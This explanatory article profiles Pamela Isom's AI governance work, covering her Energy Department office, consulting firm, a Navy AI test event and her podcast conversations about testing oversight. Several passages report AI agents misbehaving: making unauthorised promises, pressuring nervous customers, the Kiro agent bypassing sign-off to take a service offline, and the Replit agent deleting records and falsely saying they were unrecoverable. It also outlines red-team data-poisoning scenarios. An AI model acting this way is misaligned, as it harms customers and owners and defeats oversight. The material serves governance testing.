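# Pamela Isom's work on AI governance after the US Department of Energy

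## From the Energy Department to IsAdvice & Consulting

Pamela K. Isom is a US technology executive who directed the Department of Energy's Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office until September 2022. She now runs IsAdvice & Consulting, a small advisory firm in Virginia, and hosts a podcast called "AI or Not". Both the firm and the podcast focus on AI governance, meaning the rules, roles, checks and records an organisation uses to decide how its people may build, buy and use AI. Most public information about her work since 2022 comes from biographies that reflect her own account, so it matters which parts other sources confirm.

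Day-to-day AI governance is largely record-keeping. Houlihan's November 2026 opinion piece, *What AI governance demands of the teams putting it into practice*, recommends linking each use of AI to a responsible owner, a risk assessment and evidence supporting its approval. A hospital that buys software to sort X-rays, for example, should be able to name the person responsible for it and produce the document recording its approval. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that puts an AI system to use, and the company that built the software is the developer, though some organisations are both.

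The task gets harder with AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as sending messages or changing records. Somebody may notice a mistaken answer before acting on it, but an agent has already acted by the time anyone notices its mistake.

Isom's work also uses terms from security testing. Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail, as an attacker or a careless user might. A purple team usually means attackers (the red team) and defenders (the blue team) working together to find and fix weaknesses. The US Navy, whose AI test event appears in Isom's biography, uses "purple" differently.

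### Government career

Isom spent most of her career in industry. According to American Security Project's *Pamela K. Isom*, the fullest current biography, she held senior posts at Dell, IBM and Hewlett Packard Enterprise between 1990 and 2014. In 2015 she joined the US Patent and Trademark Office, where she ran application engineering and development.

Isom moved to the Department of Energy in July 2018 as a deputy chief information officer. The department created its AI office in September 2019. Isom became the office's acting director in April 2021, and the Department of Energy's *Welcome Mrs. Pamela K. Isom as the new Director* (2021) announced her permanent appointment on 2 August of that year. A department spokesperson later confirmed to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, that she had stepped down on 9 September 2022. The department had not announced a successor at that point.

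Isom therefore led the office for about seventeen months, thirteen of them as permanent director. Her American Security Project biography gives "2018–2022" beside the title of director, but those dates fit her whole time at the department rather than just her time leading the office. The biography also lists her as chief data officer, a post that appears in neither the 2021 announcement nor MeriTalk's report of her departure.

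The office's job was to coordinate AI work across a large and scattered department. In a 2022 interview with The Business of Government, an IBM research centre's magazine, Isom described one team that reviewed the department's AI investments for gaps and another that handled strategy and partnerships. The second team also ran the AI Advancement Council, which Isom led. The council began in April 2022, and MeriTalk described its purpose as coordinating the funding and development of algorithms and holding agencies to account for how they used them.

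Isom said in the interview that governance began with an inventory, because the department had to know what AI it had before it could decide what to do with it. She divided the life of an AI system into four parts. The first is the supply chain, where an organisation establishes what hardware, software and components it relies on. The second is data acquisition, including where the data came from and who has handled them since. The third is secure deployment to the right destination. The fourth is monitoring, where the organisation compares the system's performance with what its owners intended and watches for harm and attacks. Isom told the magazine that her office aimed to stay closely involved with models after deployment.

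The best-known product of this period is the department's AI Risk Management Playbook, a guide that pairs risk scenarios with steps to reduce each risk. According to *Pamela Isom*, a MeriTalk profile from her time in office, she led the playbook's development. She told The Business of Government that her office was developing it with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes voluntary guidance on AI risk, the national AI initiative office, and some industry partners. The playbook also covered AI running on field equipment, such as unmanned vehicles and emergency responders' personal devices.

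At the time of the interview, the playbook was unfinished. Its release was planned for 2023, which turned out to be after Isom left. A departmental task force was also going to look at setting up independent teams to verify AI systems, and the office was developing tools to audit and certify them. The interview is good evidence of what Isom started and of how early she held the views she now sells as advice, but not of how much of the programme the department completed.

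### The firm

*ISADVICE & CONSULTING LLC*, an entry on GovCon in Box, a site that compiles data about government contractors, gives the firm's founding year as 2022 and its address as Dumfries, Virginia. No other public source for the founding year has been found, and the entry gives no month, so it is unclear whether Isom set up the company before or after leaving the department. The entry also lists the firm as a certified woman-owned small business, which makes it eligible for certain federal contracts.

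American Security Project lists the firm's services as AI innovation, compliance, policy, privacy, data protection and data integrity, which means ensuring that data are accurate, complete and not wrongly altered. The firm's contractor profile adds cybersecurity governance, workforce development, training and confidential coaching, and includes "AI audits" among its keywords. These services closely match Isom's government work, in which she was trying to build an inventory of AI systems and a way to check where data came from.

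There is no public record of whether clients have asked for this or what resulted. Neither profile names a client, and there were no case studies or published results in a search for the firm's work. This shows little, since advisers often promise confidentiality and a small company may have little reason to publish, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge the size of the business or the effect of its advice. The two better-documented activities are both connected to the federal government.

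### The microgrid project

Isom is the principal investigator on a project to develop AI-powered microgrids. According to the American Security Project, the Department of Energy supports the project, which aims for resilient and intelligent energy infrastructure.

A microgrid is a local power system with its own small energy sources. Dunaief, writing about a separate project at Stony Brook University, notes that many microgrids use wind or solar power and some run on natural gas or diesel. They appeal mainly because they can keep supplying power when the wider grid fails. The Department of Energy adds that generating power close to where people use it reduces transmission losses and can delay expensive network upgrades. High upfront costs, complicated design and regulatory barriers have held back their adoption.

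AI could help run such a system, which must keep matching a small and often variable supply to demand. For example, the University of Alaska Fairbanks plans to combine utility data with virtual replicas of the grid to forecast demand, detect abnormal conditions and support decisions in real time. The Department of Energy also has a research plan for AI in microgrids, which covers reliability, cost and protection against cyberattack. Protection against cyberattack involves both of Isom's specialities, because an AI system that helps control a power supply is also a new target for attackers.

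How her project does any of this is unknown. Isom's biography doesn't list the project's partners, site, method, results, award number or award amount, whereas UAF names its research partners and the participating electric cooperative.

The department usually funds research at small companies through two programmes, SBIR and STTR. HigherGov's *FY 2025 Phase I Release 1* shows that first-phase grants in one 2025 round were capped at $200,000 or $250,000, depending on the topic, and could last up to twelve months. If IsAdvice holds a grant of that kind, the project is a modest feasibility study. But nothing public ties the firm to either programme, and web searches turn up no federal award record in its name. Such a record might still exist in the government's own databases. For past grants, the Department of Energy's *Awards* page directs readers to the Small Business Administration's search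 tool.

### The Navy test event

The American Security Project also reports that IsAdvice was selected in 2025 for a Navy-led AI testing exercise, where Isom contributed to red and purple teams. The Crane division of the Naval Surface Warfare Center (NSWC Crane), a naval laboratory, organises the exercise, which the Navy calls the Robust Artificial Intelligence Test Event (RAITE).

Nearly 50 people attended the first Robust Artificial Intelligence Test Event (RAITE), which dealt with computer vision (Gray, 2023, *NSWC Crane hosts first Robust Artificial Intelligence Test Event*). By the following year, it had expanded to include autonomous vehicles, critical infrastructure and cyber operations. Tyler Fitzsimmons, who leads RAITE, said the aims included closing gaps in how the military tests AI and giving military personnel confidence in the technology (Gray, 2024, *NSWC Crane looks to expand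 its AI efforts through annual RAITE event*).

The 2025 event was open to universities, companies and government bodies. NSWC Crane's *Special Notice/Request for Information* (2025), issued in March, limited submissions to five pages or five slides. Applicants had to describe in a few sentences each technology they wanted to bring, estimate its readiness and confirm that it could run in an unclassified setting. They could volunteer for as many scenarios and teams as they liked. The Navy offered no payment or contract, and participants had to cover their own costs.

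There were six planned scenarios:

| Scenario | Blue teams | Red teams |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor tracking | Track drones and ground vehicles with camera and radar, and alert a human to any attack | Disrupt the tracking by cyber or physical means |
| Group search | Send drones and ground vehicles to find a physical target | Disrupt the search by cyber or physical means |
| Data poisoning | Supply a vision or language model, then run the version that comes back | Corrupt the model, openly or covertly |
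| Language models | Run a local model with set prompts or actions | Weaken the model or its operator's confidence in it |
| Security cameras | Detect and follow people moving through a building | Defeat the detection with physical and digital attacks |
| Critical infrastructure | Defend industrial controls, cameras and a computer network | Slip past the monitoring and disrupt the control hardware |

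The scenarios differed in how much the red teams knew. A red team with "black box" access can see only a system's inputs and outputs, while one with "white box" access can examine the model itself. The data-poisoning scenario was white box by default. Blue teams placed a model in a shared folder, red teams tampered with it and uploaded the result, and blue teams then ran the altered model at the event to see the damage. Red teams could alter these models permanently, but their attacks in scenarios involving physical equipment had to be reversible.

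NSWC Crane defined purple teams as passive teams that would collect or analyse data from the attacking and defending teams. This matches Gray's report that the purple team at the 2024 event observed and then provided metrics. Another small company, Chronos Operations, signed up for similar work in 2025. Collins, in *Chronos Operations Joins NAVWAR-Hosted AI Evaluation Event RAITE 2025*, describes its task as analysing data after the tests to identify technology gaps. Isom's purple-team role was therefore probably measurement. That is useful experience for somebody who advises on auditing AI, but it differs from the joint attack-and-repair exercise that a cybersecurity specialist would expect from the phrase "purple team".

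Selection means that the Navy read a short application from IsAdvice and judged the firm worth including. It was not a contract award or an endorsement of the firm's services. IC News' *Greystones Group to join RAITE 2025* (2025), which reproduces an announcement by Greystones, another participant, reports that the Navy chose more than 50 organisations. Greystones called the group competitive but did not disclose how many had applied. Like IsAdvice, it was to serve on red and purple teams.

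The plan was for five days of testing in late October 2025 at Playas, New Mexico, with some participants joining remotely. It is harder to establish what happened there. NAVSEA, the laboratory's parent naval command, lists its AI news through July 2026, but the latest RAITE item is Gray's report on the 2024 event. Isom's biography describes her part as adversarial, resilience and physical testing, without naming the scenarios, the systems or any findings. Her participation is plausible and the event was serious, but an outsider cannot assess her performance.

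### Credentials and advisory roles

Isom holds other positions alongside her work at the firm. American Security Project lists her as an adviser to government executives through the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that works to improve the federal government, and as a member of Germanna Community College's advisory board since 2025. She also teaches AI governance. AAFEA's *Pamela Isom* lists her as technology director of the association, which represents African American federal executives, and says she sat on a White House subcommittee on machine learning and AI in 2022.

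MeriTalk credits Isom with two Gears of Government awards and a 2021 Federal 100 award for contributions to government technology. Her current biography lists two Federal 100 awards. The second may have come after MeriTalk published its profile.

The credential closest to Isom's present business is ForHumanity Certified Auditor for AI, algorithmic and autonomous systems. ForHumanity is a nonprofit that writes criteria for auditing such systems and trains people to apply them. The certificate shows that an individual has trained in that method. It is not an accreditation of IsAdvice or an assessment of any AI system Isom may have examined. The only public source found for the credential is her biography at American Security Project, which mentions no audit that she has carried out.

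## The AI or Not podcast and its guests

Isom has hosted the interview podcast "AI or Not" since 2024. Its home page gives only the year it began, but she marked its second anniversary on 16 June 2026, so it probably launched around the middle of 2024. Because her firm publishes no client work, the podcast is the largest public record of how she thinks about AI.

Isom introduces her guests on *AI or Not* as business leaders, and the show's description is aimed at professionals, leaders and innovators who want to use AI. The nine episodes in her feed from January to early May 2026 are exactly two weeks apart and run from 25 to 55 minutes. In mid-August 2026 the podcast had 65 episodes on its host's website, including an introductory episode zero with no guest. If Isom has kept to the two-week schedule, the total is now about 73.

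Little is known about how many people listen to Isom's *AI or Not*. In late February 2026, the podcast had a perfect score on Apple Podcasts, but from only four ratings. Its entry in the podcast directory Rephonic gives no public listener figures.

### Who appears on the show

The episode list for AI or Not names guests but doesn't give their jobs. Together, the descriptions on Apple Podcasts, Rephonic and Audible give an occupation for every guest on 22 consecutive episodes, from late August 2025 to mid-June 2026, or about a third of the show. The table sorts these guests by main occupation, though several would fit in more than one row.

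| Main occupation | Guests | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers, data specialists and technology managers | 6 | Gonzalez, Hartman, Nerella, Gandhi, Mohan, Lozano |
| Scientists and researchers | 4 | Coffee, Vaidya, Budil, Fiammante |
| Former federal officials and staff | 4 | Wynn, Linard, Bray, Oliver |
| Security specialists | 3 | Pullum, Carrato, Imanian |
| AI governance and policy specialists | 2 | Mohebali, Benjamin |
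| Founders of advisory or training firms | 2 | Richardson, Bernard |
| Psychologist leading a task force on electrifying Native lands | 1 | Julien |

Many of these people come from Isom's professional circle. Four of the 22 work or used to work for the Department of Energy or its national laboratories, and a fifth, Brandon Lozano, works for IsAdvice. Brian Spears, the guest in the earlier AI or Not episode *Brian Spears and Pamela Isom*, directed an AI centre at Lawrence Livermore, one of those laboratories. None of the 22 descriptions mentions a current job at a company developing the leading general-purpose models. The show is therefore better evidence of what worries people who adopt, secure and oversee AI than of what AI developers think.

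### Separating Isom's views from her guests'

Isom usually opens episodes with a recorded notice that guests' views may not be those of the host. At least one episode, a live recording with Hal Daumé and Amy Cyphert, lacks the notice, but their views may not be hers either. She may invite guests she disagrees with, and her "I appreciate that" is a courtesy rather than a sign of agreement.

The episode summaries make it harder to tell who said what because they don't separate the speakers' views. The summary of Christopher Richardson's episode, for example, recommends smaller models built for particular fields as part of a shared "playbook". In the transcript, Richardson makes that proposal. Isom praises DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, for getting results with fewer resources, but she doesn't propose replacing general models with specialised ones.

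A claim can safely be attributed to Isom when she makes it herself or when she restates a guest's point and agrees with it. For example, she told Lozano what she thought he was alluding to and added that she agreed. When she only restates a point, she may just be checking that she has understood it. When she asked Richardson whether he thought people would find AI ineffective once the "bubble" burst, she was asking for his forecast without giving her own.

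The transcripts also contain errors. DeepSeek appears as "Deep seq", and one "I don't disagree" that evidently belongs to Isom is under Richardson's name.

### Unreliable models and chained agents

Richardson is an analyst who co-founded a research firm and advises small and medium-sized businesses. In the December 2025 AI or Not episode *Christopher Richardson and Pamela Isom*, he argued that unreliable output could burst the AI bubble. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are probabilistic, so the same request can produce a different answer each time. If people can't rely on the answers, he said, they stop using the product. Revenue then falls short, the large technology companies funding AI developers stop investing, and research slows down.

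He thought AI agents made the problem worse. He put the rate of "hallucination", meaning false or inaccurate output, at 25 to 30% for most models, and said that errors compound when one model's output feeds another. He gave no calculation, but if each step is right with probability *p* and errors are independent, all *n* steps in a chain are right with probability *p*ⁿ. At his error rates, a five-step chain would succeed 17 to 24% of the time.

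That calculation assumes that nobody catches a mistake. Agents can now do much longer work when something reliable checks each step. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) describes dozens of agents under one researcher writing a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. A computer checked the proof, so a wrong step could not go unnoticed and undermine the rest. Results are less consistent elsewhere. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

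A single hallucination rate for "most models" isn't useful either. The rate depends on the model, how hard the questions are and what the tester counts. One tester may count every wrong answer, while another counts only guesses made when the model could have declined to answer. Anyone choosing a system to deploy needs test results for their own task.

Isom replied mainly that trustworthiness is hard to measure, and she neither accepted nor disputed the 25 to 30% figure. She asked whether trustworthiness meant only an absence of hallucinations or also protection against people manipulating the data or the model, and she called for better measurements. She had also brought a projection that the AI market would grow from $371.7 billion in 2025 to $2.4 trillion by 2032, which she doubted and said she hadn't verified.

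Isom also resisted holding back on AI. She argued that the country had to pursue it to stay competitive and now needed to work out how. Richardson complained that US policy on education, chips and AI safeguards didn't match the country's stated aim of competitive advantage, and Isom replied, "I don't disagree". She agreed that the aim needed defining, and said it didn't mean "pumping out a bunch of models". Both worried about resources. Richardson objected to companies putting data centres in poor and rural areas. Isom was more concerned about water than energy, and said an earlier guest had raised the subject with her.

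### Prediction and the quality of data

In *Brandon Lozano and Pamela Isom*, the anniversary episode of AI or Not, Isom talks with a colleague. Lozano is lead AI engineer at IsAdvice, where he has worked in some capacity since late 2024, so his agreement with Isom is not independent support for her views.

Lozano described a large language model as a very advanced version of a phone's autocorrect. It predicts what would sound right after the user's words, based on patterns in its training data, and in his view it doesn't think or offer a truly new insight. Skewed training data will therefore produce skewed output, even though people may treat a machine as neutral. He had seen this problem as a student, when he researched how police in California used data. An attacker could also alter the data on purpose. Lozano argued that even a company with no interest in ethics should know where its data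 came from and who could change them, because this is basic security.

He also worried that AI-written text is filling the internet, so that new models learn from the output of old ones and progress stalls. This is a reasonable concern about collecting text indiscriminately, but training on AI output can also work well. Developers commonly train a model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation.

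Isom replied with a problem of her own. She sometimes asks an AI tool to check her grammar, and once told it that she wanted to emphasise a particular point. The tool then kept bringing that point into unrelated conversations, and she now has to check that it hasn't slipped back in. She said this happened because the tool had learned what interested her. Lozano added that it was using a "memory" feature. Such features typically store notes from earlier conversations and add them to later requests, without changing the underlying model. For organisations, this means that a tool's answer may depend on information the user has forgotten giving it.

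Isom then made the broadest governance claim in the four conversations, that the ethical guidelines companies already have for their staff should also apply to models and data. She didn't mind if a company called them something other than ethics.

Lozano also described some of the firm's microgrid work, which Isom's biography barely covers. He said his main project was a database tool to speed up the adoption of microgrids. The information needed to plan one is scattered across separate systems, and some of it is in handwritten documents. People he and his colleagues interviewed said they relied on consultants or on whatever a single piece of software could do. A tool that brought the information together could make planning cheaper and easier to repeat, and might make investors more willing to commit. He withheld further details for research security reasons. This is probably the project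 that the Department of Energy supports. If so, its AI helps people plan microgrids, and nothing he said suggests that it would run one.

### AI for science and the limits of scale

Kim Budil, the director of Lawrence Livermore, was more optimistic about what AI could do for research. In the February 2026 episode *Kim Budil and Pamela Isom*, she discussed Genesis, a Department of Energy programme that aims to double research productivity within a decade. It involves all 17 of the department's national laboratories, private companies and universities.

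Her examples were mostly physical. Livermore compresses tiny pellets of fuel with lasers to produce fusion, the reaction that powers stars. In 2022 it became the first laboratory to get more energy from fusion than the lasers delivered, producing 3.15 megajoules from a little over two. Its best result at the time of the interview was over eight megajoules. AI can help researchers design better targets or find materials that survive years of radiation. It can also monitor a 3D printer and correct errors during printing.

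The main obstacle she described was data. The department's facilities produce enormous amounts of it, but staff have to organise it before a model can learn from it, and classified material needs separate infrastructure. Livermore's El Capitan, then the world's top-ranked supercomputer, contains about 45,000 graphics processors, the chips commonly used to train AI. Budil thought the laboratories would probably need even more computing power.

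Isom brought up AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. Budil thought claims that AGI was around the corner were hype. She said models had become much smarter but didn't think as people do and couldn't do the same kind of creative, exploratory work. She compared data centres drawing a gigawatt with the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, and doubted that greater scale and more data would be enough. She added that she might be wrong and was not an expert.

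AI systems had already made some discoveries in mathematics and computer science by then. In 2023 Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which pairs a language model with a program that scores its suggestions, found an eight-dimensional cap set (a collection of points with no three in a line) larger than any known before. In 2025 the company's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than a well-known method from 1969 needs. These results are also hard to reconcile with Lozano's later remark that models don't offer new insights.

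They don't settle whether scale alone would be enough for AGI, because both systems relied on an automatic checker as well as a language model. The energy comparison doesn't settle it either, since a system can be far less efficient than a brain and still do the work.

In her short response, Isom went further than Budil, who had said that machines had not *yet* learned to do what people do. Isom said that they could not top the human brain, "so we shouldn't try, I guess". She gave no argument for this and went on to recommend paying attention and taking part in the research. The remark is her own, but it is too brief and offhand to support a detailed account of her views on AGI.

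### Helping people, and the laws that already apply

In early 2025, Isom recorded the AI or Not episode *Hal Daumé, Amy Cyphert and Pamela Isom* before an audience in Washington. TRAILS, an institute for trustworthy AI in law and society, hosted the recording. Daumé, who directs TRAILS, is a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, and Cyphert teaches law at West Virginia University.

Daumé wanted researchers to build AI that helps people do their work instead of replacing them. He thought replacement had attracted more effort partly because the data are easier to get. A developer can record what a worker produces and train a system to reproduce it. To help that worker, the developer has to understand how the job is done, which tools the person uses and what they would like help with. It is useful for deployers to ask about these things too, since a system that copies an employee's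 output may not help the employee.

Cyphert argued that a government that declines to write AI rules is still choosing to leave AI to copyright, antitrust and privacy law, and to lawsuits by people who have been harmed. She thought each of these was too narrow to reflect everything society wants from AI regulation. She understood why legislators hesitated, because a rule tied to computing power could soon be out of date and a badly drafted one could hold back innovation. Executive orders were quick to issue but easy to reverse, and President Trump had just rescinded his predecessor's order on AI. She thought international cooperation was unavoidable in the long run, although she admitted that the politics were unfavourable. Meanwhile, she advised people to start with the AI policies of their own universities and employers.

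Isom didn't take a position on that argument. On law, she raised a personal question about copyright. She sings, and hears music in her head that she can't write down, but she won't ask AI to compose it because the music is hers. Daumé distinguished the question of whether developers may train models on copyrighted work from the question of whether anyone can own what a model helps to create. He knew a composer who liked using AI to produce otherwise impossible vocals but also feared losing her work to a machine.

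Isom's clearest assertion in the episode was about DeepSeek, whose low costs were then in the news. She urged listeners to count the "total cost" of a cheap model, including what happens to their data, and she doubted the claims about DeepSeek's energy use. In the Richardson episode about ten months later, she cited DeepSeek as evidence that US companies could also do more with less, but she still had questions about privacy. She would presumably advise an organisation choosing a model to consider both cost and privacy.

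### Loss of control and extinction

No one in the four conversations discusses AI escaping human control or causing human extinction. Budil came closest when she warned against releasing a powerful technology without thinking through the consequences. She wanted the national laboratories involved because they work in the public interest and are used to looking for ways that technology could cause harm. Lozano mentioned cheap drones that use AI to find their targets, but only to show how common robotics had become.

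According to the summary of his March 2026 episode, David Bray, a former chief information officer of the Federal Communications Commission, thinks the real risk is the erosion of the shared spaces in which people reason together, not a rogue superintelligence. In her February episode, software engineer Hina Gandhi described an agent that ignored its instructions and corrupted a live database.

Four transcripts are a small sample of more than 65 episodes, and Isom's questions are mostly about careers, business and practical advice. They don't show whether she considers extinction a serious risk, a remote one or a subject outside her podcast's scope.

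## Testing an organisation's governance as well as its AI models

Isom's most distinctive advice is to "red team the governance". By this she means testing whether an organisation's limits, approvals and responses work when an AI system misbehaves, as well as testing the system itself. She explained the idea most fully in January 2026 as a guest on Security Matters, a podcast run by the identity security company CyberArk. The phrase about stress-testing governance "before something breaks" in the summary of CyberArk's *Red teaming AI governance* (2026) echoes the host, David Puner. Isom described red teaming as "trying to find flaws before someone else finds them". The subject had also come up about two weeks earlier on her own podcast, in an episode with Evan Benjamin.

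### From unauthorised promises to tested limits

Isom starts from the fact that AI agents can make decisions and commitments beyond their authority. She described an agent that promises customers discounts or airline tickets that company policy doesn't allow. She said this happens today, though she named no company.

Such an agent could still pass a security test, because testers mostly look for ways an attacker could steal data or take control. As Puner pointed out, nobody has attacked this agent. Isom complained that organisations leave red teaming to their cybersecurity teams, even though some of these failures don't sound like cybersecurity issues.

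The organisation has to test what happens after an agent exceeds its authority. Isom asked how long a company would take to discover that an agent had committed it to an airline ticket, and whether it would find out from a customer's complaint or because its accounts didn't balance. A company can measure the delay by having a test agent make an unauthorised promise and timing how long staff take to notice.

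It can also test its escalation path, the set route for passing a doubtful decision from an AI system to a person with authority over it. Isom had recently dealt with a moving company whose AI agent treated the parts of her exercise equipment as separate items and produced a huge invoice. She had to call several times before she reached a person who could correct it. She blamed testing that covered only the "happy path", where customers behave as the designers expect. Phil Hartman, a guest on her podcast in November 2025, had a similar problem with his insurance tool, which, according to Isom's episode summary, worked well with up to ten vehicles but became chaotic with more.

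In another of Isom's examples, a hypothetical one, an agent learns that nervous customers decide faster, so it starts telling them to decide within 24 hours. No rule required this, and a company wouldn't tell its managers to behave that way. Isom would test for it using the company's existing ethical policies.

In her only client example, an AI tests the staff. An unnamed client built a "shopper agent" that, like a mystery shopper, poses as a student trying to enrol. The staff don't know about the agent, and the client watches whether they admit only eligible students, give improper discounts or escalate when they should. Isom said officials at the organisation tended to follow a policy for 60 or 90 days and then return to old habits. The example shows that she applies the idea to ordinary office procedures as well as to AI systems, but she gave no results.

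Isom advised having people from across the organisation choose the test scenarios, and asking what could go wrong if they didn't test. She said buyers should check vendors' claims, and organisations should stress-test checkpoints to show that they work. Somebody should check an agent's recommendations, including whether last week's advice still applies. When Puner asked for one piece of advice for security leaders, Isom told them not to over-delegate authority to AI and to set clear limits.

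Isom distinguished all this from auditing, which checks whether an organisation follows its documented procedures. A company could pass an audit because every large refund has a manager's signature, even if the manager signs without reading.

### Identity, access and logs

A limit on an agent's authority needs something to enforce it. James Imanian, who works on identity security at CyberArk, discussed this in the AI or Not episode *James Imanian and Pamela Isom*, which Isom released on 21 April 2026. In computing, an identity tells a system who or what is making a request, and therefore what the requester may access. Software has identities as well as people. Imanian said CyberArk had found an average of 42 machine identities for every human one in a study of medium-sized organisations, and 82 or 83 when it repeated the study. CyberArk sells tools for managing these identities, so it benefits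 if the problem looks large.

Imanian placed AI agents somewhere between people and machines. They work independently, as people do, but they run around the clock and can create other agents. He thought each one should have its own identity, with access suited to its task, because an agent will try very hard to finish the job. It may ask the personnel department for colleagues' salaries if the figures would help it reach its goal, which an employee would know not to do, and only its access rights will stop it. Investigators also need a log of what each agent did. Imanian said that Microsoft's Copilot had collected information inside an organisation without recording this in the audit log.

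Isom concluded that organisations need governance playbooks for agents' identities. She also said that in her own business she sometimes has to raise somebody's permissions for a particular purpose, and that it's easy to forget to lower them afterwards.

Excess permissions can let an AI agent bypass a rule that otherwise seems sound. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug in 2025. The agent bypassed the two-person sign-off required for production changes and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. A governance test could have tried to bypass the sign-off in the same way beforehand, using a harmless change.

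This incident is one of 695 that Wang and colleagues collected from two public databases. They sorted the failures into twelve types and found that each type occurred both when people took part in every step and when the agent took the lead. The way the organisation had set up the agent, as well as the model itself, affected what users could see, stop or undo. This is good evidence for Isom's claim that testing the model isn't enough, because a developer can't test every deployer's permissions and approval rules. The databases record only publicly reported failures, so they can't show how often agents fail.

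### The deleted database

In the AI or Not episode *Hina Gandhi and Pamela Isom*, Gandhi described a case she had read about online, involving a coding agent from Replit. A business owner told the agent not to put fake data in the database, but it did so anyway and then deleted the customer records. It also told the owner that the data could not be recovered, but engineers restored it. Wang and colleagues report that the deletion happened in July 2025, during a freeze on changes.

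LeAnn Oliver, a former Department of Energy official, probably described the same case in the AI or Not episode *LeAnn Oliver and Pamela Isom*, although she believed the system was still in development. She proposed a basic rule that an AI system must never wipe data without asking a person. An instruction alone may not be enough, because in Gandhi's account the agent already had instructions and didn't follow them. Removing its permission to delete records would have been safer. A governance test should therefore check whether the agent can delete a copy of the data, regardless of its instructions, and whether staff can restore the data from a backup.

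Gandhi concluded that people still need to verify what AI produces. Isom agreed that human judgement "should never be set aside" and expected many workers to become reviewers of AI output. She also raised the objection that someone who has to double-check everything might as well have done the work. She said it wasn't that simple, but didn't explain how much checking is worthwhile.

### Choosing which decisions need a person

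Oliver, a former deputy for policy and governance in the department's information office, described governance as risk management and proposed matching the checks to the possible harm. In her view, an AI system that only runs chemical calculations needs few restrictions, but one that controls the manufacture of a dangerous chemical needs many more. Low-risk systems can have more freedom, as long as somebody considers the risk before switching them on and monitors them afterwards.

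Isom said she would want a person to make certain decisions, including those about medical interventions, shutting down the power grid and "islanding" a microgrid (disconnecting it from the main grid so that it runs alone) under uncertainty. She admitted that it is difficult to work out where such decision points should be.

Isom and Oliver differed slightly on how widely to test. Isom argued that a company selling cars in Hawaii should test them in snow, because unexpected things now happen so often. Oliver thought the company could test for Hawaiian weather first and do more before selling the cars in Alaska. Oliver's approach is cheaper, but somebody has to notice when conditions change. Such a change can be hard to spot with an AI agent, because a software update or a new type of customer may be enough to cause it.

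### An illustration: the refund agent

In an invented example, a retailer uses an AI agent to handle 1,000 refund requests a day, and the agent gets 2% of them wrong. A person needs three minutes to check a request, so checking them all would take 50 hours a day, the work of more than six full-time employees. The retailer decides to check only the 10% of requests above a spending limit, which takes five hours. If the errors are evenly spread, a reviewer would see only two of the day's 20 errors, and the other 18 would go unchecked.

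| What people check | Requests a day | Hours a day | Errors that reach a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request | 1,000 | 50 | 20 |
| Requests above the limit | 100 | 5 | 2 |
| Requests above the limit, plus a random 5% of the rest | 145 | 7.25 | 2.9 on average |

The limit may still be sensible because it catches the most expensive mistakes, but the retailer learns almost nothing from it about the other 900 requests. Reviewing a random sample of 45 of them each day takes another two and a quarter hours. The sample has about a 60% chance of including at least one error on one day, and about a 94% chance over three days.

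A test of the model would show that the agent is 98% accurate. For a governance test, the retailer would add requests whose correct answers it already knows, without telling the reviewers. Some would be below the limit, and some would split one large refund into several small ones. The test would show whether the payment system enforces the limit or the agent is only instructed to respect it. It would also show whether reviewers reject the wrong refunds, whether an unhappy customer can reach a person, and how long the 18 unseen errors continue before anybody notices. The retailer would also learn who has the authority to stop the agent and whether it can reach that person on a Sunday.

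The agent's accuracy doesn't determine how much review it needs either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. People had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same reliability. In the refund example, the extra review would take almost five hours a day.

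The timing of checks matters too. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes a trade-off between spending time reviewing every action and spending it finding and redoing mistakes at the end. Its participants wanted some checkpoints in between. For refunds, the best checkpoint is just before the payment goes out, since recovering the money later is much harder.

### Whether this is still red teaming

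Some specialists would object to Isom's use of the term "red teaming". In *AI Red Teaming*, Spring and Bawa, two officials at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), define AI red teaming as third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems. They treat it as one part of software testing, a field with more than four decades of experience, and warn against recreating what already exists. The International Telecommunication Union's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) also defines it narrowly, describing expert teams that simulate attacks and realistic threats against AI systems.

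Isom uses "red teaming" more broadly. She would test the organisation as well as the system, and she thinks anyone in the organisation can do it, whereas CISA's definition requires an outsider. Some of her examples already have established names. The shopper agent is mystery shopping, and Spring and Bawa would count her tests outside the happy path as ordinary checks of whether software copes with unexpected inputs. If "red teaming" covers all of these, a client who pays for a red team could get a workshop instead of a test by outsiders.

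Red teaming had a broader meaning before it came to mean testing AI models for flaws. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the practice to early nineteenth-century Prussian war games, in which red pieces represented the enemy. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US military used red teams to challenge its own planners' assumptions. Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teaming has lost this purpose by concentrating on flaws in models. They want red teams to include managers, lawyers and risk staff, to examine governance structures as well as models, and to ask whether human oversight would work in practice.

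History therefore supports Isom's broad use of the term, but Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that specialists don't agree on what AI red teaming should cover, and that some of it may be done more for show than for protection. A client can avoid the resulting confusion by writing down what the testers will attack, what they may do and what counts as a failure. CISA's insistence on outsiders is also worth keeping for the most serious risks, since the people who designed an approval process may not try very hard to defeat it.

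### How well people catch AI errors

A more serious objection is that human oversight may not work well enough to be worth testing. Organisations do depend on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation.

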